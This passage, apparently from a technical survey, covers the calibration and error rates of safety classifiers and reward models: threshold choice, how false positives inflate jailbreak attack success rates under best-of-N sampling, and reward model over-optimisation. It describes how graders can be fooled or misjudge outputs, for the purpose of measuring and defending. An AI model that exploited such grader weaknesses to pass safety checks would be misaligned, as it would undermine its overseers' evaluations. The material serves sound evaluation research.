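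Newer classifiers are still unevenly calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared thirteen on seven test sets and found average ECEs from 8.75%, for their own LLaDA-Guard, to 25.8%, for a small Granite Guardian model. Qwen3Guard 8B was best at ranking harmful text above harmless text, but its ECE ranged from 3% on one set to 27% on another.

The two studies also got different results for the same grader on responses from the SafeRLHF dataset. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 25.3% in the earlier study and 7.4% in the later one. Lek and colleagues kept only requests that came with both a safe and an unsafe response, while Liu and colleagues sampled at random, which may explain much of the difference. A published ECE is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a grader will be on a team's own outputs.

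### Why a refit may not carry over

Corrections fitted on one dataset can worsen calibration on another. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, a small set of safe and unsafe requests. Applying it to WildGuardMix responses raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%. With 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix, ECE fell to 8.6%. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, found a similar pattern in seven models that judge images. After they chose and calibrated one prompt for each model, average ECE was 4.2% on the benchmark that supplied the labels and 13.3% on another. They also set thresholds to flag at most 5% of safe inputs, but on the second benchmark the average share flagged exceeded 5% with every method they tried.

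A change in the base rate is easier to repair. If harmful outputs have become rarer but still receive the same range of scores, the team can convert the scores with one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Suppose a team calibrates its grader on a sample in which half the outputs are harmful, then uses it where 1% are. In the sample, a score of 0.8 means the odds that an output is harmful are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1/99, the overall odds of harm in the new setting, gives odds of about 0.04, so about 4% of the outputs that score 0.8 there are harmful.

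*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this correction for content filters. The correction doesn't work if the outputs themselves have changed, for instance because a new attack produces a new style of answer. The team then needs fresh labels, though perhaps not many. The guide cites a study in which 50 labels recovered most of the lost calibration.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

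Suppose a grader blocks every answer it flags. Blocking a harmless answer costs the company $10, and letting a harmful one through costs $40. If an answer has probability p of being harmful, passing it costs 40p on average and blocking it costs 10(1 − p). Blocking is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 10 / 50 = 0.20.

The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability. This table applies each possible threshold to the 1,000 outputs from the first example, using the raw scores:

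| Block scores from | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs $40 | Total cost if a miss costs $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (everything) | 0 | 680 | $6,800 | $6,800 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 240 | $4,800 | $7,800 |
| 0.50 | 88 | 168 | $5,200 | $9,600 |
| 0.70 | 126 | 106 | $6,100 | $12,400 |
| 0.95 | 174 | 54 | $7,500 | $16,200 |

When a miss costs $40, the best policy is to block everything scored 0.30 or more. This matches the rule, since 28% of the outputs scored 0.30 are harmful, compared with 12% of those scored 0.05. When a miss costs $90, the rule's threshold drops to 0.10, so the outputs scored 0.05 should be blocked too. Someone who took the raw scores at face value would pass them, which would cost $1,000 more than blocking everything. At those costs, the grader isn't accurate enough to be worth using.

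Many teams choose a threshold without stating how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which reports on several trained safety classifiers, gives one threshold that maximises Youden's J. Maximising J amounts to flagging every output whose probability of harm is above the base rate. If 1% of outputs are harmful, this implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which may not be what the team wants.

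The same paper offers a stricter threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful case. This threshold misses no harmful cases in the sample used to set it, but a single mislabelled output can lower it, and new harmful outputs can still score below it.

A team can also set two thresholds and send the outputs between them to people. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested this with a classifier for text and images. When the classifier abstained on the half of cases where it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses labelled cases to choose the cut-off for a judge's uncertainty, so that the judge's error rate on the cases it decides stays below a chosen limit with, for example, 95% confidence.

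The consequences of each kind of error matter when a verdict leads to an action. A team that only wants to estimate how often a model misbehaves can use any threshold with a reasonable J, then correct the estimate using a calibration set labeled by both people and the grader.

### Scores that no threshold can rescue

If harmful and harmless outputs receive the same distribution of scores, every threshold flags the same share of both. A threshold that flags only 1% of harmless outputs will also flag only 1% of harmful ones. JailJudge's scores came close to this on one model in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

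Refitting can't help such a grader, because a rising curve keeps the outputs in the same order. Refitting would give every output a score of roughly the base rate, which would make the grader well calibrated but useless. Weng and colleagues included a grader of this kind, which gave every input a score of 0.403, the share of unsafe inputs in their training data. Its ECE was between 2% and 3% on both benchmarks. Averaging the scores from 15 differently worded prompts gave higher ECEs, 11% and 16%, but ranked the inputs better than chance, with an AUC of 0.73. ECE should therefore be reported together with AUC.

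Some graders separate the classes well overall but still fail when false positives must be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to detect unsafe text, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. With reasoning, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe text at the default threshold but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe text. At a stricter threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the version with reasoning caught only 13.8% of unsafe text, compared with 40.0% for the version without it.

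The reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the grader was wrong. In one example, the model's estimated probability that a safe request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Na found that 99.8% of another reasoning grader's scores were at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust a threshold. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, asking a model to state its confidence in words worked even less well, catching nothing on several datasets at a 1% false positive rate.

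### Stronger models need a new threshold

A threshold that suits one model's outputs may not suit another's. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, the 70B model's wrong answers passed more often than the 8B model's with 16 of 19 reward models.

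The larger model's correct answers scored higher too. Suppose a reward model gives the smaller model's correct answers about 2 points and its wrong ones about 0, and scores everything from the larger model one point higher. A threshold of 1 rejects most of the smaller model's wrong answers but only about half of the larger model's, although the gap between correct and wrong answers is 2 points for both. Raising the threshold to 2 for the larger model makes the error rates about equal.

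Iyengar did this by setting a separate threshold for each generator (the model that writes the answers), so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often than the smaller model's with only 9 of the 19 reward models, about what chance would give. These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, and they come from one pair of 2024 models on one test set. Setting separate thresholds also requires labels for each generator's answers.

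Fixed unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and check the results, have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as the grader and a much larger set of tests as the reference. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes that show up only on unusual inputs. All 17 models are older, so these figures don't apply to current ones, but it is still good practice to measure the grader's errors again whenever the generator changes.

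Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, seem to report the opposite, that weaker models produce more false positives. They divided by the programs that passed, whereas Iyengar divided by the programs that were wrong. Suppose GPT-4o gets 90% of 1,000 programs right and Vicuna-7B gets 10% right, and the tests pass every correct program:

| | GPT-4o | Vicuna-7B |
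|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 31 | about 14 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 31% | 1.5% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 3% | 12% |

A passing program from the stronger model is more likely to be right, but the tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

### One attempt or several

The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the grader can choose from. Iyengar studied this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using attempts by an older 32-billion-parameter agent from the R2E-Gym project. The grader, a language model, estimated the probability that each proposed fix was correct. With one attempt per bug, the agent solved 32.5% of the bugs without a filter and 25.1% when the grader rejected fixes scored below 0.5. The grader rejected about 23% of the correct fixes, and there were no other attempts to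 replace them.

With a single attempt, filtering cannot raise this success rate, because rejected and wrong fixes both count as failures. Rejecting doubtful fixes may still be worthwhile if a wrong fix does more damage than no fix.

With more attempts, rejecting a correct fix matters less because another may pass, and the filter can stop a wrong fix from being submitted. Iyengar's method predicts success from the error rates in a small labelled sample. It selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. On average, it came within 0.33 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.6 points short.

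## How false positives accumulate when many outputs are screened

Extra attempts helped Iyengar's software agent by giving it more chances to produce a correct fix that passed the grader, but they also create more chances for a wrong output to pass. Similarly, if a grader wrongly flags even a small share of harmless outputs as harmful, a study that screens enough of them will almost certainly report a harmful output, even if the model never produced one.

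### The chance of at least one false alarm

Call the false positive rate f. A harmless output avoids a flag with probability 1 − f, and N independent ones all avoid it with probability (1 − f)^N, so

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| False positive rate | 1 output | 10 outputs | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
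| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a grader wrongly flags harmless outputs at a rate f and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 63% after 1/f harmless outputs, which produce one false alarm on average. Few safety graders achieve a rate as low as 0.1%, and even at that rate, 10,000 harmless outputs produce about ten false alarms. The best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single request.

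To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 10,000 outputs, a grader would need a false positive rate of about five in a million. No team could realistically check this by hand, because to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, it would have to label about 600,000 harmless outputs and find that the grader flagged none of them.

Standard evaluations count an attack on a request as successful if the grader flags any of the outputs, so each extra attempt adds another chance of a false success. Suppose a model always refuses harmful requests, and the grader has a false positive rate of 1%. With one attempt per request, the measured attack success rate is about 1%. With 100 attempts per request, it is about 63%. A reader comparing the two results would conclude that repeated attempts break the model's safety training, although the model never gave a harmful answer.

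### Keeping one flagged output

Most models do give harmful answers occasionally, so the flagged outputs are a mixture of real and false ones. Let p be the base rate of harm and t the grader's sensitivity. For a single output,

a = tp is the probability that it is harmful and flagged, and

s = tp + f(1 − p) is the probability that it is flagged at all.

A team draws N outputs and keeps one of the flagged ones at random, or simply the first. The probability that the grader flags at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever flagged output the team keeps, the probability that it is harmful is a/s, which is the grader's precision. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the team ends up with a harmful output:

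success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to samples from several models. The second factor can't exceed 1, so the probability of success can't exceed the precision a/s, no matter how many outputs the team draws.

The classifier that Lin and colleagues checked had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 13.7%. If 1% of outputs are harmful, the share of outputs that are both harmful and flagged (a) is 0.0098, and the share flagged overall (s) is 0.145, so the ceiling, a/s, is 6.8%. The table assumes that every attempt at every request has the same 1% chance of producing harm.

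| Attempts per request | Requests with at least one flag | Requests where the kept output is harmful | Coverage (at least one output is harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 54% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 96% | 6.5% | 18% |
| 100 | 100% | 6.8% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 6.8% | 100% |

After 100 attempts at each request, the attack's success rate could be reported as 100%, 63% or 7%. The 100% figure is wrong on any definition of success, because it counts every request with a flagged output, even if that output is harmless. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 63% of the requests. But each request also has about 14 false alarms, so if a team keeps one flagged output per request, only about 7% of the outputs it keeps will be harmful.

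*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the attack success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision. This estimates the 7%, which is the right figure for an attack that stops at the first flagged output. An attacker who can read all the flagged outputs and recognise a working answer has a success rate closer to the 63%.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the average wait for a first flag as 1/s outputs, where s is the fraction of outputs the grader flags. Here that is about 7 outputs, but on average one output in 100 is harmful. A search that stops at the first flag therefore usually stops at a false positive, before any harmful output has appeared.

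### Why missed outputs matter less

The ceiling depends on two ratios:

odds that a flagged output is harmful = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

The ratio of this classifier's sensitivity to its false positive rate is about 7. When 1% of outputs are harmful, that ratio would have to be 99 for half of the flags to be correct. Raising sensitivity from 98.4% to 100% would only increase the maximum share of correct flags from 6.8% to 6.9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 91%.

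When a grader raises false alarms, the share of requests for which the team finds a harmful output levels off below 100%, even if the grader never misses one. A grader that misses many harmful outputs but never raises a false alarm still lets the share approach 100%, only more slowly. If it catches half of them, the team finds a harmful output for 39% of requests after 100 attempts and for 99% after 1,000. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves both results.

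Their theorem treats false positives and missed harmful outputs separately, but real graders make both errors. If Lin and colleagues' classifier caught only half of the harmful outputs and kept the same false positive rate, the ceiling would fall from 6.8% to 3.6%, because a smaller share of the outputs it flags would be harmful. A grader could also miss every harmful output of a certain kind, in which case more attempts would never help. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility but don't know whether it happens in practice.

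Agrawal and colleagues studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. On one benchmark, Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the incorrect ones. If a grader judged whole answers at those rates and 10% of the answers were correct, sampling without limit until it accepted one would raise the success rate only from 10% to 13%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the high false positive rate partly to a widely used training set in which 73% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14% of the full solutions are. Steps are usually correct even in solutions that fail, so the reward model is trained on relatively few mistakes. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect next steps reduced the false positive rate on the benchmark to 47%, which is still very high for repeated sampling.

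Whether a false positive rate is low enough depends on how rare correct outputs are. When the false positive rate f is about equal to the share p of outputs that are correct, and the grader misses few of those, roughly half of the accepted outputs are wrong. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) found the same dependence when dividing a fixed number of attempts among many problems in mathematics, programming and formal proof. On the hardest set, using a related model's past results to decide which problem to try next raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. Most of this gain remained when the grader rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost none remained when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. In Bae's setup, a problem leaves the pool once the grader accepts an answer, so a false acceptance ends the search on an unsolved problem, while a false rejection wastes one attempt.

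### Raising the threshold

If the grader gives scores, a team can increase precision by raising the score required for a flag. For example, if a stricter threshold reduces sensitivity to 10% and the false positive rate to 0.1%, precision rises to about 50% at a base rate of 1%. However, the team must then screen about 500 outputs on average to get the first flag, instead of 7.

Dorner and colleagues work out how far this can go. As the threshold rises, sensitivity and the false positive rate both fall towards zero, and what matters is the ratio between them at the strictest settings. If that ratio settles at k, the ceiling for an arbitrarily strict threshold is

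kp / (kp + 1 − p).

If 1% of outputs are harmful and the grader is at most 20 times as likely to flag a harmful output as a harmless one, at most 17% of its flags are correct. If it is at most 100 times as likely, the limit is 50%. Every flag can be correct only if some harmful outputs score higher than every harmless one. A threshold set between them would then flag only harmful outputs, and the first flag would come after a finite number of outputs.

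Good results with a few attempts do not reveal this ratio, because they depend on lenient thresholds, which use a different part of the score range. Dorner and colleagues prove that two graders can perform identically up to any budget before one goes on to reach perfect accuracy and the other stops improving. In one of their experiments, two graders chose answers to a school maths question about equally well when few samples were available, but one did much better with many. A team that plans to screen 10,000 outputs per request therefore can't rely on a success curve from the first 50.

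A grader's measured error rates give better forecasts of success at large sample counts than its early success curve does. Iyengar simulated a grader on real samples from the MATH and CodeContests benchmarks and used the first 32 samples per problem to predict success with up to 8,192 samples. A standard growth curve fitted to the early success rates missed by 7.6 percentage points on average because it kept rising after actual success had levelled off. The success formula, fitted to error rates from labelled samples, missed by 1.9 points.

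### Why a late acceptance is suspect

If the base rate of harmful outputs for a request is known, a flag on the hundredth output is as trustworthy as a flag on the first, because the grader's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) doesn't depend on how many outputs it screens. But a team doesn't know the base rate for each request, and the rate varies between requests. When the grader has passed 99 outputs in a row, the model probably rarely or never gives a harmful answer to that request, so a flag on the hundredth output is more likely to be a false alarm than a flag on the first.

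Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, formalised this for mathematics problems, where the property sought is a correct solution. They assumed that the grader accepts every correct solution, so the probability that an accepted one is wrong is

P(wrong | accepted) = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)).

They then treated p as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start, and updated it after seeing one acceptance in N attempts. Averaging the formula over the updated values of p gives a simple result:

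expected P(wrong | one acceptance in N attempts) = Nf / (1 + Nf).

If a grader has a false positive rate of 5% and all base rates are assumed to be equally likely, its first acceptance is wrong 9% of the time if it took 2 attempts, 29% if it took 8, 50% if it took 20 and 83% if it took 100. These figures would probably be too low for a safety test, because most harmful requests to a well-trained model have a base rate near zero.

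Rao and colleagues also had people check the prediction. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get an accepted solution. Three mathematicians with doctorates checked 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from, and two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

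| Share of accepted solutions found to be wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7% | 10% | 13% |

The human figure rises by 21 points between the first and last groups, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 34. The rise from 28% to 35% could easily be chance. Some of the increase may also come from harder problems producing wrong solutions that are more likely to pass. The theory excludes this effect by holding f constant, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of a lower base rate.

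The standard for "wrong" was probably strict. The matching program had already confirmed the final answers, so most of these errors were presumably solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The paper describes several such lucky guesses. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent is an answer that looks like real help but wouldn't work.

One language model found about half as many errors as the mathematicians did, and the other found about a quarter as many. A team that used one of these models to confirm late acceptances would have let most of the wrong ones through.

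### Where the resampling limit comes from

The argument that false positives limit repeated sampling goes back to *Inference Scaling FLaws* (2024), by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan at Princeton. The paper appeared under a new title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In 2024, many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the unit tests. They were encouraged because coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, keeps growing with the number of attempts.

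They pointed out that resampling can't change the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, resampling can't make the weak model as accurate as the strong one. In the previous section's invented comparison, 88% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs were right, so it would stay below GPT-4o's 90% accuracy on a single attempt no matter how many programs it wrote.

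The study measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of problems, again with the ordinary tests as the grader and larger sets of tests as the reference. One of the wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but converted decimals to whole numbers. The ordinary tests contained only whole numbers, so they didn't expose the mistake.

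The study also calculated how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does damage. Each model wrote 200 programs per HumanEval problem. A correct program that passed the tests earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost up to 8 points, and the score was 0 if no program passed. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. With a large enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number was zero.

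A limit this low seems to conflict with the success formula, which never falls as N grows. But the formula has no penalty for keeping a wrong output. If a wrong output costs c points and a right one earns 1, accepting an output pays only when its probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), or 80% for a cost of 4. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mainly from hard problems, where fewer of them are right. Under Rao and colleagues' assumptions, an acceptance on attempt N is worth keeping only while

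N < 1/(cf).

With a cost of 4 and a false positive rate of 5%, the team should stop before the fifth attempt. This is a rough guide, because the false positive rate varies by problem in real tests.

The share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no obvious reason for the difference. They studied only programming, used old models, and assumed that their tests never reject a correct program.

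Later work supports the main argument but makes the limit less absolute. Dorner and colleagues' result means that a team can change the limit when the grader has an adjustable threshold, which unit tests lack. Iyengar shows that success levels off quickly if the grader has some minimum false positive rate on every problem. If the rate is close to zero on some problems, success on those can keep rising for much longer.

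### Fixing the number of attempts

A team that samples until it gets a flag will always get one eventually, after 100 attempts on average if the false positive rate is 1% and the model is harmless. The team should fix the number of attempts before the evaluation starts and use the same number for every model and attack it compares. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that can't be meaningfully compared. For example, the success rate of an attack with 10,000 attempts per request can't be meaningfully compared with that of an attack with one.

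Publishing the success rate at several values of N, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, instead of only the last, also helps a reader who knows the false positive rate compare the curve with what false positives alone would produce. At f = 1%, a harmless model gives measured rates of 1%, 10% and 63% at the first three values. If the published curve follows those numbers, the evaluation has found no evidence of harm. If 30% of requests have a flag at N = 10, false positives at a 1% rate can't explain most of them.

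The best protection is to have people read the flagged outputs and to count a request as a successful attack only when they confirm that one of its outputs is harmful. False positives then add to the reading but don't create false findings by themselves. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people judged about 22% of the flagged outputs harmful, so a reader would go through four or five flags on average to find one that is. For an attack on 100 requests, reading up to five flags per request means reading at most 500 outputs, which a small team can do.

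Readers who check flags also make mistakes, and these accumulate in the same way. If a reader wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms and reads 50 of them for one request, the chance of at least one wrong confirmation is 64%. Limiting the number of flags read per request and having a second reader check each confirmed case together keep this chance small.

### Collecting several flags per request

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag is real with probability q, independently of the others, then

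P(at least one of k flags is real) = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Flags collected | Precision 22% | Precision 83.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 84% |
| 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 13 | 96% | over 99.9% |

The right-hand column uses the precision that Gao measured for the HarmBench classifier on a standard set of labelled answers. A team that trusted that figure would stop after two flags. If the precision under heavy sampling were 22%, both flags would be false positives for 61% of those requests. The team needs to measure precision on the attack under test, at the planned number of attempts.

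The rule has a weakness when the team can keep sampling for as long as it likes. If the model always refuses a request, a grader with a 1% false positive rate will still produce ten flags after about 1,000 attempts, and all ten will be false. The precision for that request is therefore zero, rather than the 92% in the table.

Requiring several flags within a fixed number of attempts makes a grader's false positives less likely to condemn a harmless request. With 100 attempts and a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless request gets at least one flag 63% of the time, but five or more only 0.3% of the time. But the stricter rule misses rare harm. If the model gives a harmful answer on 10% of attempts and the grader catches nearly all of them, the request reaches five flags about 99% of the time. If the model does so on 1% of attempts, the request reaches five flags only about 5% of the time,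 although the model has probably given at least one harmful answer. A team worried about rare but serious harm would do better to read the flagged answers than to require more flags.

### When the attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that outputs are independent and that each has the same chance of being harmful and the same chance of being misgraded. Both chances vary between requests, sometimes widely.

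Iyengar measured how uneven difficulty affects coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in a given number of attempts. On 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on an average of 27% of attempts per problem. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. The formula still works if a team applies it to each problem separately and averages the results, but using the average base rate gives a figure that is much too high.

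False alarms also cluster on certain requests. Lin and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged refusals that discuss the danger, so a request that prompts long explanations can trigger false alarms repeatedly. The two hypothetical graders below have the same overall false positive rate of 1%, and each screens 100 attempts at each of 100 requests that the model always refuses.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on two requests |
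|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% on every request | 50% on two requests, 0% on the other 98 |
| Requests with at least one flag | about 63 | 2 |
| Requests with five or more flags | fewer than 1 | 2 |

When false alarms cluster on the same requests, fewer requests have one, so counting the first flag is less misleading. But requiring several flags also becomes less useful, because a request that has produced one false alarm will probably produce more. In the extreme case, 22% of flagged requests would have only real flags and 78% only false ones, so ten flags on one request would give 22% confidence, the same as one flag, instead of the 92% in the table.

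Real data probably lie between these extremes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders' accuracy differed greatly from one request to another, which suggests some clustering. It also plots, for each attack and model, the probability that at least one of several flagged outputs is really harmful. For best-of-N, a single flag gave very little confidence of a real success, and it took considerably more flags to be sure of one. A team can measure the clustering in its own evaluation by reading several flagged outputs per request for a sample of requests. If the flags for a request are nearly always all real or all false, reading one or two per request is enough, and the team would do better to use the time to check more requests.

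Some attacks, such as GCG-REINFORCE, use a grader's score to choose their next attempt, so their later outputs are no longer random draws from what the model would say. The search may find a kind of harmless answer that the grader reliably flags and then produce it repeatedly. A false positive rate measured on ordinary refusals can be far below the rate on these outputs, so evaluators should measure it on outputs from the attack, including late ones.

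## Picking the highest-scoring output with a reward model

Keeping every flagged output treats a score just above the threshold the same as a much higher one. A stricter rule is to generate N outputs and keep only the one that the reward model scores highest. Developers use this rule to get better answers, and the best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used it to find harmful ones. The highest-scoring output may be very good, or the reward model may have badly misjudged it. As N grows, misjudged outputs can start to get the highest score.

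### A reward model that gets worse at the top

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. A reward model scores the correct ones around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong ones around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, both in a normal distribution. A random correct answer then beats a random wrong one 71% of the time, which is respectable. But the share of answers that are correct depends on the score in an awkward way:

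| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 48% | 65% | 69% | 60% | 37% | 12% |

Above about 2, a higher score is a bad sign. A correct answer has to be 4 standard deviations above its average to score 5, while a wrong one needs only 3.3, so most of the answers up there are wrong. Generating more answers pushes the winning score into that region:

| Answers generated | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
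|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical winning score | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Chance that the winner is correct | 50% | 61% | 65% | 63% | 46% | 21% | 6% |

The team would do best by sampling about five answers. With 100, picking one at random would work better than picking the highest-scoring one. If the team instead picked at random from the answers scoring above 1, its success rate would level off at about 66% as it sampled more answers.

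If the wrong answers also had a standard deviation of 1, 99% of the answers scoring 5 would be correct, and generating more answers would always help. Yet the AUC, an average measure, would only rise from 0.71 to 0.76.

Iyengar proves the general rule that, as N grows, the chance that the chosen output is correct approaches the precision among outputs with the very highest scores. With 64 outputs, the chosen one comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time (1 − 0.99^64 = 47%). A fault confined to that 1% can therefore make nearly half of the choices wrong while barely changing the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark.

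### The "gold" model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and then falls. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then picked answers with a small reward model and scored those answers with the gold model.

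The small model's own score kept climbing with N, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, this curve fitted well:

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model ordinarily writes. It grows slowly with N, from 1.4 at N = 10 to 5.9 at N = 1,000. In the formula, d is the square root of KL, α sets the early gain, and β sets the later loss. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at about 150 answers, and the gain would vanish only at about 24 million.

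Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL.

The gold model is also a reward model, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the smaller ones, where a person would notice them. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what labellers mark as better and what people want. Real over-optimisation could therefore start earlier than it does in these curves.

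In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later studied how the peak depends on the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They tested selection from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The highest gold score reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only 40%.

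The curve's exact shape is less certain than its slowness. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The theory behind the curve implies that N should grow with the amount of preference data, so a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons should support choosing among far fewer outputs than one trained on a million. The theory doesn't give a team a specific N, though. Aouad and colleagues found each peak from the gold scores, which a team has only if it has labels.

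### Which errors make quality fall

Random noise in the scores isn't enough to make true quality fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise that varies as much as the quality does. An output that scores 2 points higher is then 1 point better on average. The top-scoring output tends to be worse than its score suggests, but higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall they saw must have another cause, and they suspected it came from scoring outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and keep giving them higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

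*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how other kinds of error affect the winner's quality when quality has an upper limit. If large errors are somewhat more common than in a normal distribution, as in a Laplace distribution, the winner's quality rises but levels off below the maximum. If very large errors are more common still, an extreme score eventually carries almost no information about quality, and the winner is no better than a random output. The worst case is when errors vary more on bad outputs than on good ones. The winner can then be worse than a random output even if the errors are normally distributed, as in the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5.

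### Four patterns of scaling

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Going from one answer to two helps if a random correct answer usually outscores a random wrong one. What happens in the long run depends on which group has more answers at the extreme top. With normally distributed scores, that gives four patterns:

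| Average score of correct answers | Spread of correct answers' scores | From one answer to two | With unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Wider | Improves | Always correct |
| Lower | Wider | Gets worse | Always correct |
| Higher | Narrower | Improves | Always wrong |
| Lower | Narrower | Gets worse | Always wrong |

The pattern in the third row is over-optimisation, and a small pilot would miss it. Yano and colleagues estimate where the turn comes by asking when the two top scores draw level:

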